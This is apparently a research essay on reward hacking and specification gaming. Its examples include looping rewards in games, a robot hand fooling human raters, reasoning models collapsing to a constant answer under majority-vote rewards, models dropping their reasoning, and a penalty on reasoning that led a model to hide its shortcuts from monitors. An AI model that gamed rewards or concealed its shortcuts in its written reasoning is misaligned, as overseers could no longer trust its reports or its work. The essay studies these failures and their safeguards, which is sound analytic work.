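Before training, designers can use this result to test a shaping reward by adding it up over a series of moves that returns the world to its starting state. A lecture from Brown University (2024) explains that, without discounting, the total should be zero for every such loop. If it is positive, an agent can collect the reward repeatedly, although this is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds both the loop's penalties and what the agent would get for finishing the task.

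The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear. An OpenAI agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

Mikayel Samvelyan contributed a case from the strategy game StarCraft II to the 2026 collection *AI Finds A Way*. He and his colleagues had rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields, but some enemies' shields recharge. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the enemy. If damage of 10 points earns 10 and recharging carries no penalty, each loop earns 10. A potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining health and shields would subtract those 10 points during the recharge.

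The test also flags the grasping reward for the brick, because an agent that keeps the brick in place earns 0.25 at every step while nothing changes, which is a one-step loop. Under the potential-based version, the agent would gain about 0.25 when the brick passed the height limit and lose it when the brick came down, so flipping the brick would no longer compete with stacking it. But the test also flags a correctly measured grasping reward, so the researchers couldn't have learned from it that they were measuring from the wrong point.

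Novelty rewards always fail the test because they add reward for new screens and never subtract any. A more useful check for Pokémon is to count the rewards the agent can collect without leaving one place. In the example above, the count was 800 with the low threshold and one with the high threshold.

### Limits of potential-based shaping

The designer still has to choose the potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A poor potential therefore acts like poor initial estimates, which the agent has to unlearn. Klassen notes that the value of each state under the best policy would make an excellent potential, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. The distance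 to the goal is a reasonable substitute on a simple grid, but a good estimate is much harder to write down for a game like Pokémon Red, which requires the player to do many things in the right order.

The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, and an agent may not find that policy in the time available. If γ is 1 and a time limit ends each attempt after a fixed number of steps, the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so the agent gains by ending in a state with a high potential. Treating the potential as zero at the end of every attempt removes this incentive.

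According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used shaping rewards that are simpler than potential-based ones but may change the best policy.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy under the main reward even if that reward is wrong.

### A hand in front of the camera

When a goal is hard to put into a formula, people can judge the agent's behavior instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a network to predict a reward for each moment. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

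P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If people choose the first clip 75% of the time, the best fit makes its total predicted reward, R₁, about 1.1 higher than the second clip's, R₂. If they choose each clip half the time, the totals are equal. The agent trains on these predicted rewards.

A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. This example comes from OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017), though Krakovna and colleagues credit it to the paper that the announcement accompanied.

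A robot hand hovering in front of an object can look the same on screen as one grasping it. If people can't tell the two apart, a reward model trained on their judgments predicts the same reward for both, and hovering is easier because it requires no control of the fingers. The same ambiguity about depth allows false geometry in 3D scene reconstruction, where a flat picture near the camera can match a photograph of a distant scene.

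More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't have helped, because people would have kept making the same mistake. More comparisons do help when people can see the fault. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

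OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A second camera at a different angle would probably have worked too.

### A hallucinated Oracle and items that don't exist

A program that checks the screen can make the same kind of mistake as a person. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues with the dungeon game NetHack. The agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Getting there requires fighting, planning and surviving for a long time, but the reward function checked only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent.

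The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than expected, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate. While the character hallucinates, the game keeps changing how each monster looks, and a nearby monster often came to look like the Oracle.

The loop test can't detect this, because the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, not for progress along the way. Checking the monster's true identity instead of its displayed symbol would fix the fault. Earlier agents hadn't found this shortcut. Klissarov and colleagues suspect theirs did because it explored more effectively, helped by a reward based on a language model's judgment of what counts as progress.

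In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, an agent playing Minecraft found a glitch that put a crafting table in its inventory without the agent crafting one. The reward function counted the table, but the agent couldn't use it to make a wooden pickaxe, which it needed to reach the more valuable rewards.

The agent didn't come to rely on the glitch when the researchers started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human games, in which players routinely make tables and simple tools. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that once an agent can regularly reach the later rewards, it loses more reward by faking an item than it gains.

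## Reasoning models trained for agreement that give every question the same answer

A program computed the NetHack agent's reward from the game's screen, but a language model can also train on a reward that depends only on its own answers. In majority-vote training, the model attempts each question several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Developers use this method mainly for reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer. Developers don't need to know the correct answers, so they can apply the method to questions that nobody has solved.

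The structural constraint is that a model's answers to the same question agree. The intent is that they agree because they are correct.

### Why agreement is evidence

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for trusting a vote. If each of N rollouts is independently correct with probability p, the probability that more than half of them are correct is

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

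where the sum covers every k above N/2. With p at 0.6, this is 79% for 15 rollouts and 98% for 101. With p at 0.4, it is 21% for 15 rollouts and 2% for 101. More votes therefore reveal the model's favorite answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the chance of the vote missing the favorite is at most e^(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

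When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half of the vote, because mistakes tend to differ. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors over dozens of other numbers, its most common answer will usually be correct.

Treating agreement between rollouts as evidence of correctness assumes a fixed model. Before majority-vote training, separate rollouts reach the same number mainly because of the question. Once agreement is rewarded, training strengthens anything that makes rollouts agree, including habits that have nothing to do with the question. The same amount of agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is right.

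### Eight rollouts

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 and the model attempts it eight times.

| Final answers | Most common | Average reward | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 9, 15 | 12 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 12 | 7 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 12 eight times | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 eight times | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model trained for agreement can earn the full reward on every question by always answering 0. A model that solves every question can earn no more than that. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that giving the same response to every question is an optimal policy under this reward. This policy can also be much easier to learn than solving the questions, which requires a reliable method for each kind of problem.

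Once a model's answers all agree, the reward also can't make them vary again. Training typically compares each rollout's reward with the average for its question. In the first row, the five rollouts that answer 12 score 0.375 above the average and the other three score 0.625 below it, so training makes 12 more likely. When all eight answers agree, every reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing to the update. Many developers also penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior, which could make the answers vary again, but Shafayat and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001.

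The researchers used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as when the reward was based on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the majority-vote reward jumped. By then, the model was producing almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

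### Correct working with a final answer of 0

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) compared several substitutes for plentiful, correct labels. The researchers tested Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 trial attempts. This removed questions that were too easy or too hard to learn from, but the filtering itself required correct answers.

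In the majority-vote runs, the models trained on 1,024 questions. A model answered each question 16 times, the most common answer became the label, and the first eight rollouts were used to update the model.

Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rahman and colleagues print two of its rollouts from step 846. One question was how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. The model derived the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other question was how fast a wheel can spin when a constant torque τ₀ drives it against friction. The model derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, but again gave 0 as its final answer. Both rollouts earned the full reward because all the other rollouts for the same question gave the same answer.

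The two selected examples show that a collapsed model may still be able to solve the problem, though not how often its working stayed correct. The majority vote depends only on the final answer, so replacing that answer is enough to satisfy it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had already used a model that answers 0 to every math problem as its example of how to exploit a majority vote.

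Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved under majority voting on both mathematics and science. Its mathematics run stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose. On science, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward jumped suddenly, and then its performance dropped.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain the collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept those labels fixed. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Fixed labels don't reward a model for changing all its answers to 0, but majority-vote labels can, because they change along with the answers.

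### The collapse proposition

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that majority-vote training makes a model certain of whatever answer it already favors. For a given question, let π be the probability of the model's most likely answer. Their proposition is that gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward drives π to 1. In the proof, each step raises ln π by about

η π ‖∇ ln π‖²,

where η is the step size and ∇ ln π is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. This amount is never negative, and ln π can't exceed 0, so they conclude that ln π rises to 0, which means that π reaches 1.

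The proof covers one question at a time and omits the penalty for moving away from the original model. It assumes that each step is small enough for a linear approximation and that the most likely answer wins every vote. The second assumption often fails with few rollouts. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one wins a vote of three rollouts 43% of the time.

The last step of the proof has a gap too, because a quantity that keeps rising may level off below its upper bound. The conclusion holds if the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, because the increase is then at least ηπ(1 − π)², which stays well above zero until π is close to 1.

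*PowerFlow* (2026) proves a more careful version, which assumes that every answer starts with some probability, that one answer is the most likely, and that each update uses the average over all possible votes. Real training uses sampled votes, which the theorem doesn't cover, so a less likely answer can win by chance. Such a win tends to last. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), which proposes a law for forecasting the winner, reports that across 1,792 questions, no answer was overtaken after reaching a probability of 95%.

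### One answer per question, or one answer for all

The proposition describes lock-in, where a model becomes certain of one answer to each question. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the same reward, but its accuracy can differ. Suppose a model's rollouts are right half the time, and the correct answer is its most common one on 60% of the questions. If it locks in its most common answers, its accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. If it answers 0 to everything, its accuracy falls to the share of questions whose answer is 0.

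How thousands of questions end up with the same answer depends on the weights they share, so a proof about a single question can't explain it. Shafayat and colleagues saw no drop in accuracy when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, although for nearly every problem the model came to give the same answer each time. They suggest that with so few problems, the model quickly settles on an answer to each, and the updates then stop. With a steady supply of new problems, the updates continue to favor agreement, and a constant answer produces agreement even on problems the model has never seen.

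Lock-in also limits what a model can learn. In March 2026, Yang, Xia and colleagues, in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 30 problems and tracked the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. With majority voting as the reward, this share rose much faster than with correct answers and soon reached its maximum, and accuracy stopped improving at around step 125. Majority voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 62.7%. The comparison favors the correct answers because the model was tested on the problems it had trained on, but it shows how much the model could still have improved when the votes became unanimous.

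*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the accuracy of the majority answer dropped sharply during training in every setting the paper compared.

### Wrong votes that cancel out

Training on majority votes nevertheless often works nearly as well as training on correct answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang argued in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) that analyzing one question at a time can't explain this, because each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to weights that all the questions share. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

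The argument rests on how vectors add. If B vectors have a typical length s and an average pairwise alignment ρ, the length of their sum is

s √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

Suppose a batch has 256 questions, each with a correct gradient of length 1. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for correct gradients on questions where a model's majority answer was right. At that alignment, the 256 correct gradients sum to a length of about 41. If 76 questions have wrong labels, and each adds an unrelated error of length 1, the errors sum to about 9. If all 76 errors pointed the same way, they would sum to 76 and outweigh the correct gradients.

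They calculated the majority-vote update and the update from correct answers on the same rollouts, for five Qwen and Llama models. After a correction for sampling noise, the two updates had a cosine of 1 within the margin of error, so they pointed in the same direction on average. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

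To test whether shared errors matter more than frequent ones, they started from correct labels and reversed about 20% of the rewards. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one stayed at about 1 when they chose the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they chose them by response length. With 31% reversed by length, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

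Majority voting should therefore work when a model's mistakes are specific to individual questions and each batch is large and varied. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail on widely shared misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. A constant answer is an extreme case of a shared error. Once 0 starts winning votes on many unrelated questions, the wrong labels all push the model toward 0 and no longer cancel out.

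This may reconcile Wilson and colleagues' results with the collapses. They report only 20 training steps of 256 questions, or 5,120 in total, whereas Shafayat and colleagues trained one model on at least 6,400 competition problems before its accuracy peaked. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 questions per step, while on Qwen3-4B-Base the shared signal began to dominate at roughly 37 to 50. In the later steps of the new run, the model's text became much more random, which Wilson and colleagues do not analyze. The model in the earlier collapse also produced random text.

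Even in these short runs, training on correct answers worked better than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, the majority answer from 64 rollouts was right 74.7% of the time before training. After 20 steps, it was right 77.2% of the time with training on majority votes and 84.5% with training on correct answers. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model this way, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

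### Safeguards

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of training methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Early stopping adds a little of that evidence. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their problems, labeled with correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labeled set was enough to decide when to stop. Early stopping preserves the gains but doesn't allow further improvement.

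They also tried taking the labels from votes by the original model, which stays fixed, so a constant answer of 0 earns a reward only where that model's majority answer was 0. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary majority voting. Wilson and colleagues were less favorable, finding that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as those from current votes but produced a much weaker version of the correct update. The two teams measured different things, and a developer planning a long run may reasonably accept slower progress in return for stability.

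Another option is to train only on easy questions. Shafayat and colleagues kept a third of the problems, those on which the original model agreed with itself most often. This selection doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model didn't collapse in three passes through these problems, and it performed about as well as a model trained with correct answers on the full set. Giving every question the same answer would still have earned the full reward, but the model could earn most of it by solving the easy questions.

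Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, also scores the reasoning. It checks whether each intermediate step makes the rollout's own final answer more likely than the answers from other rollouts. Reasoning that leads to 68.4 but ends in 0 should score badly, as long as another rollout answers 68.4. If every rollout answers 0, there is no other answer to compare with, and this part of the reward is at its maximum. CoVo adds a bonus for unusual reasoning, partly to keep the answers from becoming uniform.

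The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems that each model solved after training.

| Model | Majority vote | CoVo | Correct answers (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.2 | 78.4 | 78.2 |

CoVo beats majority voting by one or two problems out of 500. Zhang and colleagues also report that its rewards stayed accurate for longer during training, which is better evidence that it delays collapse. The final scores can't show this, because training with majority voting worked about as well as training with correct answers.

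Yang, Xia and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the rollouts produce very few different answers (three or fewer from 32 rollouts). Their full method, which also uses the model's confidence to filter the votes, averaged 53.8% on three sets of math problems, compared with 51.6% for majority voting and 78.7% for correct answers. A version that weights votes by confidence without filtering them scored 53.3%, and that weighting alone scored 52.5%, so the diversity penalty probably contributed less than a point.

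In *Co-RL* (2026), several models label one another's answers. The paper proves that a model voting on its own answers reinforces its most common answer, right or wrong. When two models label each other's answers, each one's progress depends on whether the other is usually right, so a model can correct its own mistake. This doesn't help if both make the same mistake. For example, two models that both answer 0 would confirm each other's answer.

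Before majority-vote training, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on about 43,500 math problems with full, verified reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved its results on mathematics and on a science test, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems didn't help. The gains were largest when the model had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on full reasoning also made the model's working support its final answer more often, which it had failed to do in the sucrose problem. A constant answer still earns the full reward, so the model might still collapse into giving one in a longer run.

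## Language models that change their format or wording and little else

A program that counts votes has to find the final answer in each response, so developers often train reasoning models to put their working between one pair of tags and their answer between another. The model receives a format reward if its response matches a regular expression, which is a text pattern that a program can check.

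The structural constraint is that the response must give reasoning first and then an answer. The intent is that the model works through the problem before answering. According to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), written reasoning helps models with harder problems and has also helped safety researchers, who can read it.

A regular expression can't detect whether text is reasoning. The strict baseline pattern in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) accepts any characters between the reasoning tags, including none, so a model could pass with an empty pair of tags. Only a separate reward for correct answers encourages the model to write anything useful there.

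### A bare answer that earns the same reward

Sanyal and colleagues tested what models would do if the format let them choose whether to reason. Their composite reward gives 1 for either any number of alternating reasoning and answer blocks or an answer block alone. Every run ended with the model giving only an answer block, although the researchers had expected models to reason at length about hard problems and skip the reasoning for easy ones.

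They trained six models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Yi families, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and repeated their experiments with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the six models.

| Task | Strict format | Choice of formats |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| rStar-Coder (programming) | 68.6 | 65.8 |
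| ReClor (logical reading questions) | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| Planning-Mystery (planning) | 73.3 | 70.3 |

The strict format did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons, by 3.6 percentage points on average. If the format and a correct answer are each rewarded with 1 point, a model that reasons would receive a slightly higher reward per question than one that gives bare answers, about 1.77 compared with 1.73. As with the flipped Lego brick, the model seems to have learned the shortcut because it was easier to reach.

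The models may still have done some reasoning. The pattern accepts any text inside the answer tags, so a model could move its reasoning there. Qwen-2.5 7B still solved 85.5% of the arithmetic problems, which seems high for a model of that size that writes down no steps.

### Easy formats first

In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues used three nested formats. The easy one required a box around the final answer. The medium one also required answer tags around the whole response, and the hard one required reasoning tags as well. Each format earned the same reward, so a response in the hard format collected all three. The models still learned the easy format first, usually within 200 to 300 steps, then the medium one and finally the hard one. (The paper's introduction states that they never learned the hard format, but its results section describes that reward rising last.)

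Part of this order follows from the design. Any response that meets the hard format also meets the other two, so the success rate for the hard format can never be higher than theirs. The three rates could still have risen together, but the delay between them may have occurred because an untrained model probably boxes its answer fairly often but rarely produces the full format. As in the training on verified programs, a model learns little from a reward it rarely receives.

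When the reward for the hard format was four times that for the easy one, the models again learned the easy format first, but after 150 to 200 steps they began learning the medium and hard formats together. A higher reward can therefore lead models to learn the reasoning format when the easier formats are steps toward it. According to the abstract, however, the collapse to bare answers persisted at up to four times the reward, so whether a higher reward helps may depend on how the formats are related.

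In a third experiment, each response could count toward only one format, and all three formats earned the same reward. Every run settled on the easiest format. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it may appear, because the model lost no reward by choosing the easiest one.

Sanyal and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model learned the short format and its reward rose. With a weight of 0.3, it kept writing longer responses and received less reward. In one run with Qwen-2.5 7B, the model suddenly moved away from its original behavior at around step 600, its reward jumped, and its responses became much shorter. Although dropping the reasoning block is a simple edit to a response, it took a comparatively large change in the model's behavior.

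They infer from how the rewards rise that training follows whichever part of the reward gives the steadiest gradient, and that format gives a steadier gradient than correctness. This explanation fits the nested experiment well, but it fits the constant answers under majority voting less well, since those appeared only after hundreds of steps in which accuracy had improved.

### A penalty on what the model writes

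Developers can also try to change what a model's reasoning contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Such a penalty is meant to make the model take fewer shortcuts, but a model can also avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts it takes.

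Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut carries a penalty of 0.5. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers the reward for a mentioned shortcut to −4 but leaves the reward for an unmentioned one at 1. As with the thin bridge across a gap in a vessel, a larger penalty doesn't affect an edit that avoids it.

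The measurements appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning;
- features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common;
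- the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of only about 10%, far less than the drop in vocabulary. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had actually grown.

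In a comparable run where the model's reasoning wasn't visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% increase, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on.

Google cites this run to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning is useful for monitoring only if it reflects what the model does, and a penalty encourages the model to make its reasoning look better than its behavior. The speaker in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the same reason for rewarding only a model's actions during reinforcement learning. Otherwise, training may teach the model to trick whoever grades its reasoning. The speaker admits that an earlier stage of the same training,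 on written examples, did put some pressure on the reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it truthful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added a KL penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described solving the problem honestly, possibly because the penalty discourages unusual text and such reasoning is close to what the original model would have written. In the format experiments, a stronger KL penalty kept the long responses, but these results suggest that the reasoning it preserves may not be truthful.

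### Counting one letter by counting another

A penalty that favors staying close to the original model raises the question of how much training changes inside the model. Two earlier studies examined fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. The fine-tuning strings often had exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly on those strings by counting the a's and adding one. This method correctly gives 3 for "aabbb", but it gives 2 instead of 4 for "abbbb".

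Models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning often learned this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper because it sits on top of an ability the model already has. After fine-tuning with a small step size, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at its new task. A simple classifier could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal values.

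Models with more practice at counting b's mostly avoided the shortcut, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. The intended repair was then easy to learn. A larger step size also sometimes helped models with little practice.

To test whether fine-tuning can delete an ability, the researchers trained models to write short stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then retrained them to write twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist at each stage of the retraining, for one of the fine-tuning methods at two step sizes and for a model that had never seen stories with twists.

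| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, larger step size | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned, smaller step size | 12% | 44% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, which suggests that they had kept much of the ability. But the percentages are all consistent with samples of only 16 stories, in which case the gap between 44% and 31% is just two stories. The other methods left even more of the behavior in place, with twists in 31% to 69% of stories before any retraining.

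### Toxic words that remain available

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a more realistic case. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model, write less toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, making the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely, relative to the original model.

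Each layer of the model contains a block whose output is

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x represents the text so far, each kᵢ is a key vector and each vᵢ is a value vector. The function σ is close to zero for negative inputs and increases for positive ones. When x points in a similar direction to kᵢ, the block adds a large amount of vᵢ, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments and used it to find the value vectors that make insults and swear words more likely.

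On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet it hardly changed the weights, and the toxic value vectors remained. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted x so that it matched the toxic keys less closely.

For example, suppose x · kᵢ was originally 2 and training reduced it to 0.2. The multiplier σ then falls from about 1.95 to 0.12, and the model adds much less of the toxic vector. Multiplying the key by 10 makes the product 2 again. Lee and colleagues did this to seven toxic keys, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458, while the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Multiplying a key by 10 can't reactivate a vector whose product has become negative, because the product only becomes more negative, so training must have left at least some of the products above zero.

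Jain and colleagues found the changes concentrated in a few neurons, while Lee and colleagues found them spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because methods such as DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, include a KL term that discourages large changes. They didn't test this, and the two studies also used different models and tasks. Training the same model on the same preferences with and without the term would test the explanation more directly.

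Both studies used models far smaller than those now in use, and a larger model may have other ways to produce the same text. The scaling test also covered only DPO on one kind of behavior, so it is weak evidence about long reinforcement learning runs like those that removed the reasoning blocks.

### When a small change is enough

A defender of DPO could reply that it worked as designed. Its loss rewards less toxic text and discourages other changes, and Lee and colleagues note that the result matches this objective. Deleting the toxic vectors might be a mistake, since a model that helps moderators recognize insults may need them. The small size of the change is not a fault in itself, just as it was not for a program repair that corrects one character.

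We find this argument about the weights persuasive. A small change that generalizes is better than a large one that doesn't. The format experiments also support this, because the model that dropped its reasoning had moved further from its original behavior than the one that kept it.

The argument depends on the behavior being reliable, though, and what counts as reliable depends on how people will use the model. If a company releases the weights, anyone can scale seven vectors or continue training. Lee and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 examples undid a model's safety training. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer can do this by accident when fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose. A developer who wants the safety training to survive such changes can test it by fine-tuning a copy on ordinary tasks and measuring the unwanted behavior again.

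People who can use the model only through the company's servers can't change its weights, so a bypass may be enough as long as no prompt gets around it. GPT-2 medium didn't meet even this standard, because its toxicity score on the provoking prompts was still almost half the original before anyone tampered with the model.

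## Does explaining the mechanism predict the cheap edit?

Each of the nine cases has at least one explanation for its cheap edit, but most came after someone had seen the edit. A mechanistic diagnosis is a testable account of what in the loss, gradients, data or model internals causes the edit. Several accounts can fit an edit that has already happened, as the competing explanations for false 3D geometry show. A diagnosis that predicts the edit is more useful because the designer can change the check before starting the run.

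### Four tests

Four questions help to judge a diagnosis:

- Did someone state it before the run?
- Does it say which edit will appear?
- Does removing the named cause remove the edit?
- Does it hold in new settings?

In the example of the gap in the vessel, the explanation fully passes the test. The check ignores width, so we can predict the thin bridge without running the optimizer. A large enough penalty on missing width removes the bridge, and the same arithmetic works for gaps of other lengths. But this example is easy because we know the whole loss and assume that the optimizer finds its lowest point. In a real network, each weight affects many outputs, and training may not reach the lowest point.

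### A forecast for majority votes

*The Race Is Decided Early!*, published in November 2026, comes closest to a full forecast. It presents a law for majority-vote training that a developer can use, before training starts, to calculate the probability that the model will lock in each possible answer to a given question.

The researchers chose 500 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options (A to J), for each of three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. In most runs, the model trained on one question, usually with eight sampled letters per step, until one letter reached a probability of 95%.

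A model gives each letter a score called a logit, and the letter's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If training could adjust each logit separately, the outcome would depend on the initial gap between the two leading letters and on luck in the early votes. Once one letter has a clear lead, the majority reward widens it.

In a real model the logits share weights, so a step that changes one letter's logit changes the others too. The kernel is a table of these side effects:

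K = J Jᵀ

Each row of J holds the slopes of one letter's logit with respect to all the trainable weights. The side effect that matters most is what the researchers call spillover. As the trailing letters lose votes, training pushes their logits down, and this drags down whichever of the two leaders is more strongly linked to them. The probability that the runner-up wins is about

P = Φᶜ((ζ + B) / (σ√η)),

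where Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal random number exceeds x. The leader's initial advantage is ζ, the difference between the two logits. B is the shift caused by spillover, σ measures the randomness of the votes, and η is the effective step size.

In one of the paper's artificial examples, three answers start at 41%, 39% and 20%. The leader's advantage is ζ = ln(0.41/0.39) = 0.05. For this kernel, B is −0.083, σ is 0.467 and η is 0.01. With these values, the runner-up has about a 76% chance of winning, but a version of the law that leaves out spillover gives it only 14%. So the runner-up can be the clear favorite, and you can't tell this from the starting probabilities alone.

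### How good the forecasts were

Before training, the researchers simulated each run 2,000 times, with the kernel fixed at its starting value, and saved the forecasts. They scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the leader won, 0 if it lost). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to the actual outcomes, using the initial gap, the highest probability and how spread out the probabilities were.

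| Model | Runs | Forecast made before training | Model fitted to the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
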